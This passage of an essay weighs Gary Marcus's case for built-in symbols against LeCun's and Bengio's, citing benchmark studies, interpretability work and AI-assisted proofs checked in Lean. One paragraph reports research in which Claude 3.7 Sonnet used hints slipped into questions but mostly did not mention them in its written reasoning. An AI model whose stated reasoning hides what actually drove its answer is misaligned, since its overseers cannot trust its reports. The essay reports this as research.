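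"Jump" may not have been a fair test, because a network that has seen a word only in isolation has little evidence about how it combines with other words. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up by Loula and the same researchers that instead tested new arrangements of words the networks had already seen in combination. The networks still did not learn the rules. High scores on SCAN can also be misleading. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, and found that networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse.

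The transformer alone did not solve the problem. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) reports that transformers scored 0% on the test with longer action sequences, while an LSTM scored about 14%. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) reports that several systems that inferred the grammar in symbolic form reached 100% on SCAN. Up to this point, the SCAN results were close to what Marcus would have predicted.

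### Two ways to pass SCAN without built-in rules

Two later studies used ordinary transformers. Zhou and colleagues changed only the instructions they gave to a large language model, while Lake and Baroni changed how they trained theirs.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer with no added symbolic machinery on a stream of short lessons. Each lesson gave some example commands with their actions, followed by a new command to carry out. Word meanings changed between lessons, so "jump" might mean walking in one and looking in another. Because memorising the meanings didn't help, the network could reduce its loss only by working them out from the examples and combining them. On SCAN's "jump" test, its error rate was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer after ordinary training.

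On longer action sequences, however, the error rate was 100%. The lessons had given the network practice with new words but not with longer answers. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new lesson resembles the training lessons, even if the command is unlike any of the examples in that lesson.

They also tested people, which researchers debating systematic generalisation had mostly not done before. After studying 14 examples in an invented language, 25 participants answered 80.7% of the new questions correctly, and 72.5% of those that needed longer answers than any they had seen. The network, whose training included human-like mistakes, scored 82.4% and 77.8%. People are far more systematic than the networks of 2017 were, but they don't apply rules as reliably as a computer program does.

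Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to solve SCAN without further training. Eight examples in the prompt showed how to split a long command into shorter ones, and 14 showed how to translate commands into actions. The model then worked through the shorter commands in order, using its earlier answers to build the later ones. It scored 99.7% on the longer sequences, compared with 16.2% when it had the same 14 translation examples but no splitting.

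The researchers did some of the work themselves. They chose the 14 examples to cover every rule of the language, decided how the model should divide up a command, and let it write "LOOK" * 2 as shorthand, which an ordinary program then expanded. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that such dependence on the prompt could suggest that the model's competence is fragile.

That seems too harsh, since the model made only 13 mistakes on a test of nearly 4,000 commands. SCAN had been public for years, so the model might have seen it in training, but if it had memorised the answers, it would probably have scored higher than 16% with the plainer prompt. A better description is that the model could follow a systematic procedure but did not adopt one unless shown how. Some of its mistakes were also unlike those of a program. When it had to repeat four turns-and-runs three times, it wrote nine of them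 instead of twelve.

### The dry cleaning and the frogs

Marcus's questions to GPT-2 about the dry cleaning and the frogs came from a benchmark he presented at NeurIPS in December 2019 to test whether a language model keeps track of a situation as a text describes it. A reader who learns that the clothes are at the cleaner's and nobody has collected them updates a mental record of where they are. Because GPT-2's answers were of the right kind but wrong, Marcus concluded that it had learned which words tend to occur together and had no such record. In another test, GPT-2 continued a sentence about breaking a bottle of toy soldiers by predicting that the soldiers would "follow you in there".

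The chatbots of 2026 answer the questions about the clothes and the frogs correctly. That alone proves little, because Marcus's paper and many discussions of it are online, and later models may have trained on them. Companies can also correct failures that critics have publicised. Even without such help, a model that gets half of such questions right would answer both of these correctly a quarter of the time.

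The same caution applies to failures. GPT-2's output was partly random, so a single absurd continuation is weak evidence of how often it went wrong. Marcus reported that such errors were widespread, which is better evidence than either example. Testing whether a later model has overcome the problem requires many new questions of the same kind.

### Familiar problems with new details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) produced such questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. The researchers, most of whom worked at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 new problems. They made some harder by adding one or two clauses, such as an extra discount on a phone bill, and to others they added a clause that should not affect the answer. They tested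 25 models, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | The original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

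In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that, instead of genuinely reasoning, models imitate the steps of similar problems in their training data, where a remark like this usually calls for subtraction.

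The drop in the second column of scores is the weakest part of Mirzadeh and colleagues' evidence. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that a hundred problems is a small sample. A model that would solve 87% of such problems in the long run could easily score between 80 and 94 on a particular hundred. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the original problems as exact. In a later version of their paper, they accepted that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

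Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the openly available models and analysed the results with a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to prevent this. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, four of the eight changes disappeared. A few models probably did depend on the original wording or numbers, but the result doesn't support a general conclusion about language models.

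The irrelevant clauses had a more serious effect, lowering the scores of even the best models by 15 points or more. Many models did no better when *GSM-Symbolic* included eight worked versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, in the prompt. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) suggests instead that the scores fell because many such clauses are ambiguous. A reader told that five kiwis were small may reasonably assume that their size matters to the answer.

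To test this, the researchers had to write new clauses, since Apple had not released its own. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to add one to each of 1,000 problems and obtained 945 usable results. On all 945, scores fell about as much as in the original study. They then asked GPT-5.5 to remove every clause that might plausibly affect the answer. Only 117 problems were left, and on those the drop was between 0 and 2 points for all three models tested. One of the three was the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so the smaller drop was not due to better models.

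This explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it. A model chose which clauses to keep, so it may have favoured the ones that models find easy. Claude kept 36% of the problems and GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so they often disagreed about what was ambiguous. Some of the original mistakes are also hard to blame on ambiguity. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at prices that are clearly current, and the question adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90.

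### Longer puzzles

A second dispute began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

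The models solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but began to fail at seven or eight disks, and giving them the algorithm did not help. Marcus would expect this kind of failure from neural networks, whereas a program that can move three disks with the algorithm can also move ten.

Critics replied that the test measured whether models would write out a very long list of moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and nearly all their programs were correct. Choosing each move in the puzzle is also very simple, so a long solution does not make it a hard problem. These tests were only preliminary, but they show that the models had learned the general method.

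But knowing a method is different from being able to carry it out, and the Apple researchers had a good answer on whether their models could carry it out. The models did not run out of space. With eight disks, they typically made their first mistake at around move 40, and with ten disks they made it within the first hundred moves.

Even a small error rate can ruin a long solution. A system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, will finish the eight-disk puzzle about 77% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. The models in the experiment must have been less reliable than that. Many people would also lose their place well before move 255 without the disks in front of them. The result fits Bengio's expectation that deep learning would reason with something like human limits, and shows why Marcus wanted operations that are guaranteed to give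 the right result.

Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, had a clear design error. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, subject to rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with a three-seat boat the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the Apple study had counted failures on those versions against the models. The correction makes only a limited difference, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the lengths at which they broke down are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

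### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Tests with new details or more steps still use a familiar kind of problem. François Chollet thought that a test of intelligence should go further. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can obtain as much skill as desired by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula for reaching a given level of skill is

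intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalisation ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation is difficult when the test situations differ greatly from those the system has practised. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to reach its strength at Go. Someone who becomes a decent player after a few hundred games may be more intelligent by this measure, even though the program would win every game between them.

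In the New York debate, Marcus wanted to add priors and LeCun wanted to add experience. Chollet's formula puts both in the denominator, so adding either one makes a system more intelligent in his sense only if it reduces the need for the other by more than the amount added.

Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and then do the same to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. The puzzles require little beyond the core knowledge Spelke described, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and the organisers keep some of them secret so that nobody can train on the answers.

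GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC tests in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, reported that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the model on most of the public practice puzzles.

*ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), by Chollet and colleagues, reports that o3 scored only 3% on the harder second version of the test. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games that have no instructions. Players must work out the controls and the goal by trying actions, and the score depends partly on how many actions they take compared with people. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1%.

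| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

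Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's November figures for OpenAI's model, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives the score for Anthropic's model. The same model's score differed by nearly 30 points between the two setups. Either the adapted setup handled part of the task for the model, or the standard one kept the model from performing as well as it could.

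Even the lower scores are remarkable, because a model cannot succeed at an unfamiliar game by recalling its solution, and eight months earlier no model could do it at all. By the end of 2026, language models could explore and learn in a new environment, contrary to what someone might have argued in March.

It is harder to say whether the models became more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because the score counts the actions a model takes within a game but not what it learned before the game began. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, and the leading companies do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to check. ARC measures the numerator of Chollet's formula quite well, but most of the denominator is unknown without that information.

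### Did the weakness disappear, or did the boundary move?

In the experiment with binary numbers, the limit of the training data is clear because the network was trained on even numbers and not odd ones. For a model trained on trillions of words, hardly anyone can say what lies outside the data, so any result is easy to explain afterwards. If the model succeeds, a critic can suppose that its training data included something similar, and if it fails, a defender can suppose that it needs more data. Marcus's claim about the limits of training is testable only if someone can say beforehand which problems lie outside the training data.

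Where researchers do control the training, the evidence suggests that it shifted the limits of what networks could generalise to. After Lake and Baroni's training, the network handled new words easily but still could not handle longer sequences. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave Phi-3.5, a small language model, extra training on 10,000 arithmetic problems with one added clause. It became slightly better at other such problems but worse at problems with two added clauses.

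But the boundary has moved a long way since then. In 2017, a network could learn most of SCAN from hundreds of examples and still not manage a new verb. By 2022, a language model could learn the whole language from about twenty examples in a prompt. Its enormous training set had given it a way of learning from examples that worked even on a language it had probably never practised. The arithmetic tests show a similar change. Adding two clauses cut Gemma's score almost in half but made no clear difference to o1-preview's, so the steep decline was not a permanent feature of neural networks.

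In 2020, Marcus expected larger training sets and better architectures to help somewhat but not enough. They were enough for his own examples, but he was right on the narrower point that training on examples does not guarantee correct answers on new ones. More data makes unfamiliar cases rarer, but a model can still get them wrong, with no sign that the case is unfamiliar. When o1-preview got Liam's bill wrong, it set out the calculation in three tidy steps, and a customer would have had to redo the sum to notice the error.

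## Whether symbols must be built in or can be learned

Marcus proposed explicit symbol manipulation as the remedy for errors like the one in Liam's bill. In 2020 his "strong bet" was that any robust AI would have some mechanism for binding variables to values and operating on them. Bengio had instead bet on "symbolic-like computation" within deep learning.

LeCun rejected the idea that networks need a specific mechanism for symbols, saying "Absolutely not! I don't believe in this at all" in Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*. He said that people have patterns of activity in their neurons, not discrete symbols. He did want networks to reason, probably by finding answers that satisfy a set of constraints, and he didn't mind if others called that neurosymbolic.

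He and Bengio defended a similar view on a 2022 panel, described in Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through*. Bengio argued that because human brains also use some kind of neural network, there should be ways to get human-like reasoning from deep learning. The brain's example shows only that some neural network can reason, which Marcus can accept because he thinks the brain is a network that manipulates symbols.

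### The exchange in Noema

The fullest statement of LeCun's side is *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, a 2022 essay he wrote with Jacob Browning, a philosopher in his laboratory. They reduced the dispute to whether designers must hard-code symbol manipulation or a system can learn it. They admitted that networks were still unreliable at it. The image generator DALL-E could draw a bearded philosopher in a tropical shirt, but when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. These are binding errors, in which the system assigns properties to the wrong objects. Browning and LeCun thought it wiser to treat them as a problem that could be overcome than as a fundamental limit, since critics had announced the failure of deep learning several times before.

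They also described two accounts of where symbols come from. Nativists hold that symbols begin in the mind, and that spoken words and written numerals derive from them. Empiricists hold that people invented words, maps and rituals to coordinate what they did together, and only later used them to reason silently. If the empiricists are right, a machine that picks up symbols from human writing learns them roughly as children do.

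Marcus replied in Noema that of course symbol manipulation might be learnable, and that he had considered the possibility in 2001. He argued that how a system comes about is a separate question from how it works, so "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He also pointed to Browning and LeCun's remark that everyone in deep learning agreed that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation. Seven years earlier, LeCun had co-written a call to replace it.

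Marcus then sorted systems into three groups. Some, like programming languages, have all the machinery of symbol manipulation from the start. Others start without it but can acquire it with the right training, and the rest can't acquire it even then. He put the deep learning of 2022 in the last group, partly because Minerva, a language model built for mathematics, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. (He also cited his infant experiments, which the 30-laboratory study of 2026 has since undermined.)

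Marcus is right that learned symbols are still symbols, but his concession weakens his case more than he acknowledged. The NYU debate was about what a system needs before it learns anything. If a general-purpose network can learn to manipulate symbols, LeCun is right on that question, even if Marcus is right about what the finished system contains. Marcus's fallback was that something else, not yet discovered, must then be innate and make the learning possible. The transformer, already five years old by then, may have been a good part of that innate structure.

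Marcus was also interested in a network's internal workings, while Browning and LeCun said that the goal was the right behaviour with symbols in the world. Symbols might be in the patterns of numbers inside a network, in the text it writes while working on a problem, or in an outside program it calls, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker. Each requires different evidence, because a model might write correct algebra without anything inside it that resembles a variable, or make mistakes despite having internal variables.

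### Symbols in the text a model writes

A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, so if a problem has too many consecutive steps, the model must answer before it has finished them. Writing down intermediate results avoids this limit, because each result becomes part of the input for the next token. To multiply 47 by 36, the model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and that 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 1,692. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. In 2022, they first elicited such steps by putting worked examples in the prompt.

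Reasoning models learn to produce these steps through reinforcement learning. A developer starts with an ordinary language model and collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives a reward of 1 to attempts that end correctly and 0 to the others. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, each attempt then gets a score that compares its reward, *r*, with the rest of the group:

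A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Gradient descent makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. Nobody marks the individual steps. One of DeepSeek's models, which had this training and no separate lessons from worked solutions, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on a hard American mathematics contest. Its answers became longer, and it began to go back and check its work. (It had presumably read plenty of worked solutions in its original training text.)

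This partly answers LeCun's objection that discrete symbols are incompatible with gradient-based learning. Choosing a token is all-or-nothing, but the token's probability changes smoothly with the weights, and the method needs only the slope of that probability. A network can therefore learn by gradient descent to produce a string of discrete symbols.

Reasoning in written steps looks a good deal like System 2. It is slow and sequential, and it takes more steps on harder problems. Each step mentions only a few things, as Bengio's consciousness prior requires, and the trained network suggests which step to try next, as he wanted System 1 to do. Writing also makes bindings exact, whereas attention can mix in a little information from the wrong objects. Once a model has written "the ball is at 2 metres", its later steps use the value 2 rather than a blend of several objects' positions.

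But a model's written steps don't have to follow from one another, as they would in a logical system. The text is also an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had evidently used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. People also give poor accounts of their own thinking, so this doesn't rule out a comparison with System 2, but it does mean that reading what a network writes isn't enough to establish what happens inside it.

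### Symbols inside the network

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) instead examined the internals of a small transformer that they trained from scratch on one task. Each example was a program of 17 lines. The first 16 each set a letter to a digit or to another letter, and the last named the letter whose value the network had to give. If a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the last line names z, the network has to trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8. These chains were one to four steps long, and every program also contained irrelevant assignments, some of which branched off the correct chain.

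The researchers generated 500,000 programs and trained the network on 450,000 of them. At first, the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had learned to give the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because the long chains tended to start near the top. Much later in training, accuracy rose again and eventually passed 99.9% on programs the network had not seen.

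A high score could still come from a cleverer shortcut, so Wu and colleagues intervened in the network's calculations. They ran it on a program with b = 8 and on a copy with a different digit in place of the 8. Then they inserted the internal numbers from one position and layer of the second run into the first. If the answer changed to the new digit, that part of the network was carrying the value. They repeated this at many positions to follow the value as it moved from one line of the chain to the next in successive layers. The first step took place in layers 6 and 7 and the second in layers 7 and 8. One attention head (a unit that looks up information elsewhere in the text) took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network was reusing a general lookup.

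They also found that the network stored names and values separately. At each position, one small set of directions in its internal numbers encoded the letter and another encoded the digit. Swapping only the digit encoding between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the letter encoding did so 87% of the time.

The model never stopped using the shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the digit usually went straight to the end of the program after the first layer, without passing along the chain. The model used the general method only where the shortcut would have failed. No programmer would design a lookup like this. For the longest chains, the researchers could not trace the value all the way through, so their account of the mechanism is incomplete.

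Wu and colleagues summarise related findings in large language models. Another team traced the lookup of variables in several arithmetic tasks to nine attention heads and one other component in a model with 13 billion weights. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found what they call binding IDs, which work like matching labels on a thing and its property, in every sufficiently large model of two families. These labels still worked when the researchers moved them from one task to another.

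Later research has complicated the picture. If a model is told that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, it has to retrieve "pie" when asked what Ann loves. Several teams had found that models do this partly by position, in effect looking up the food that belongs to the second person. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) points out that those teams had either tested the idea only in narrow settings or failed to explain much of the models' behaviour with it, and argues that models use a mixture of mechanisms.

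### Marcus's mapping test

In 2020 Marcus had proposed a way to use findings of this kind. He warned that designers might build symbolic machinery into a network without noticing, so a casual look can't show whether the network is an alternative to symbol manipulation or an unrecognised version of it. The only way to find out, he argued, is to check whether the network's components map onto variables, instances, bindings and operations, roughly as chemistry maps onto physics. He wrote that a perfect mapping would be a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation, and that no mapping at all would be a defeat for symbol manipulation.

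Wu's network falls in between, though nearer the first. It has one code for names, which serve as variables, and another for digits, which serve as instances. It binds the two by holding them together at the right place in the program. Its operation is to fetch the value of whichever of the 26 letters is named.

The operation is also the weakest part of the mapping. Marcus wanted operations that work for every value of a variable, but the 99.9% figure covers only programs of the same length, with the same symbols and at most four steps. Each step seems to need about one more layer, so a 12-layer network must fail on a long enough chain, while an ordinary program can follow a chain of any length. Bengio expected his networks to have limits like this. A model can follow longer chains if it writes down each value as it goes, because all its layers are then available again for the next one.

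The result favours Bengio and LeCun on the narrower question of what designers must build in. The network's designers did not build in a definition of a variable or the separate codes it uses for names and digits. Under Marcus's classification, the network belongs with the systems that start without symbol manipulation and acquire it, at least for this one ability.

Marcus could fairly reply that a transformer starts with more built-in structure than the networks of 1998 did, because attention is close to looking up a variable. The designers supplied a kind of addressable memory, and training determined what to store in it. That is a modest amount of innate structure, and most of it is attention, which Bengio had helped to invent.

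### Mathematics with and without proof checkers

Mathematics is the best place to compare learned and built-in symbols, because it demands exact reasoning and because researchers have tried almost every way of splitting the work between neural networks and programs.

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, was a hybrid of the kind Marcus had been recommending. A program did most of the reasoning, using fixed rules to deduce everything it could from the facts of a geometry problem. When it got stuck, a language model suggested something to add to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the program tried again. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, the program alone solved 14. It solved 18 with hand-written rules for what to add, and 25 with the language model. The program had also generated the model's training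 data, about 100 million artificial examples.

AlphaProof, announced that July, gave the network a larger role. It worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The network proposed steps and guided a search like AlphaZero's, and Lean rejected any step that broke the rules of logic. Whenever Lean confirmed a complete proof, the network trained on it. AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at that summer's Olympiad, scoring one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, treated the two systems as a guide to what should come after chatbots.

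A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each entered a reasoning model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Each model solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and OpenAI's had no tools. Human graders judged the proofs, as they do for the pupils. So at this level of difficulty, a proof checker was no longer necessary to find a proof. Another company, Harmonic, also solved five problems, with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean.

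The Olympiad result is the most awkward one for Marcus in the dispute about symbols, because the proofs need long chains of exact reasoning about new problems. His one reasonable defence is that, as he suspected in 2025, companies were training their models on the output of symbolic rule systems. If so, symbolic programs may have helped to teach these models, though the companies have published too little for anyone to say how much. Even then, a network that works without those programs after training has still learned its ability.

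Lean had a different role in the proofs of 2026. In August, Anthropic's model Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but found a related result in the attempt. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians checked it, while Claude and another employee produced a version in Lean.

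On 20 November Levent Alpöge, one of those two mathematicians, released a proof of the hypothesis itself that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other things, Claude proposed how long a certain chain of constructions should be, a choice Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. The two also formalized the whole argument in Lean.

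The Lean version has 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Alpöge released no English version, at first explaining that it ran to over 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which is still too long to check by hand.

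The checking took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists the steps. Human experts had already written and vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a proof, assuming only standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel, the small program that enforces the rules, accepted all 175,187 modules of the code.

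| | What the network did | What the symbolic program did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | Suggested additions to the diagram | Made the deductions and generated the training data |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Proposed steps and guided the search | Rejected invalid steps and confirmed proofs |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's Olympiad models (2025) | Found the proofs and wrote them in English | Nothing during the contest |
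| Claude, with Alpöge (2026) | Developed much of the argument and wrote it in Lean | Checked every step |

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave much of the credit to Alpöge, Lean and Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people spent years writing. He described Lean as a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system". That description fits AlphaGeometry's deduction program better than Lean's role here. Lean can fill in routine steps, but it mainly checks arguments that others supply, and by Alpöge's account the ideas came from him and Claude.

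Marcus has a stronger argument about Mathlib. The proof builds on it directly, and other fields have nothing comparable. A biologist can't run a program to confirm that a theory about cells is correct. Alpöge's guidance mattered too, but needing help from a person doesn't show that a network needs symbolic machinery. Not all such results need so much help, either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

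### Whether tool use vindicates hybrids

Well before the Riemann proof, Marcus (2025) argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the leading companies had adopted his position without admitting it. In 2023 OpenAI had begun to let its models write Python programs and run them in a code interpreter. An interpreter is a purely symbolic system, so a language model that uses one is a hybrid. Marcus quoted Chollet, who considers this obvious and thinks AlphaGo is a hybrid too.

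Some of Marcus's evidence was informal. ChatGPT without a code interpreter gave him a crossword grid containing the word "RCRCT", while OpenAI's o3 used code to produce a proper one. In Communications of the ACM, he had also treated Apple's results on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle as proof that reasoning models fail outside their training distribution. When critics showed that models could solve the puzzle by writing a program, he counted that as support for his view too. This was consistent with his position, since he had always said that networks would do better with symbols than without them.

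Marcus's favourite evidence was a pair of charts from the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which showed the model's scores rising sharply when it could use tools. The charts support his case less than he thought. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects that two of the mathematics contests in the charts should not have had a Python setting, because contestants are meant to solve them by hand. On the other benchmark, the tools included web search, and looking something up is not symbol manipulation in Marcus's sense. Still, models clearly do better at exact calculation when they can run code. Marcus was right about hybrids, which Hinton had wrongly mocked in 2018 by comparing them to adding electricity to a petrol engine.

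Whether Marcus was also right against LeCun depends on how a hybrid is defined. Browning and LeCun had defined it as a system in which people design a symbol-manipulating module and install it, and they feared that all reasoning would have to pass through that bottleneck. A model that calls Python fits only part of this description. People wrote Python, and no gradient passes through it, but the model decides whether to use it, writes the program and interprets the result, and it learned to do these things from text and from rewards. Marcus wrote that companies were "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it". That is true of the interpreter, but the model learned how to use it.

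Supporters of hybrids disagree about this arrangement. Asim Munawar, who worked on neurosymbolic AI at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that passing messages between separate neural and symbolic systems was "not the right approach". Marcus himself doubted that adding an interpreter to a language model would be enough. He wanted much closer integration, thought it might be a mistake to keep language models at the core, and considered the explicit world models he had called for in 2020 to be still missing. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus continue to point to unreliable symbolic reasoning in large models. Tool use therefore supports Marcus's general claim that networks and symbols work well together, but not his more specific proposals for combining them.

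Marcus can count tool use as a vindication only if he denies that the line between a mind and its tools matters. If calling a program makes a system a hybrid, then a mathematician who uses Lean is one too, and the thesis is no longer much of a guide to designing a mind. He also has to explain the Olympiad proofs that a model wrote without tools. He could say that the model manipulates symbols internally, which his mapping test allows, but the model would then have learned to do so, and he would have to give up the claim that designers must supply the machinery.

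Scientific American reports that LeCun called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn, and that Sutton thought adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "probably a mistake". LeCun's claim is hard to maintain when companies routinely train networks to use interpreters, since rewarding right answers doesn't require a gradient through the program. Sutton's is hard to reconcile with Mathlib, an enormous and evidently useful body of hand-crafted symbolic knowledge. They could reply that Lean and Python are tools the intelligence uses, not parts of it. That is a reasonable answer for discovering proofs, but it works less well for trusting them, because without a checker nobody would have had good reason to believe 17 million lines from a system that sometimes makes mistakes.

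Outside mathematics, the difference between learned and built-in symbols matters most where mistakes are unacceptable. The computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri gave Communications of the ACM the example of a bank, where money that leaves one account must always appear in another. He wants that guaranteed even if the bank's software includes neural networks. A model that has learned to run the right check nearly every time does not guarantee it, so the check has to be built in as a compulsory step.

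## How far each side thought AI was from general intelligence, and how those judgements aged

Marcus, LeCun and Bengio agreed that the AI of 2017 to 2019 was far from human-level intelligence. That judgement combines several claims, and someone can accept the mildest while rejecting the rest.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The mildest claim is that existing methods are not enough for AGI. A stronger claim is that they lack a particular ingredient. A still stronger one is that scaling, meaning bigger networks, more data and more computation, won't supply it. The strongest is that AGI is therefore a long way off.

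| Claim | LeCun | Bengio | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods are not enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A particular ingredient is missing | A way to learn how the world works by observation | System 2 abilities, above all a grasp of causes | Symbols, built-in knowledge and internal models of situations |
| Scaling won't supply it | Yes, for training on labels and rewards | Yes | Yes, "probably" |
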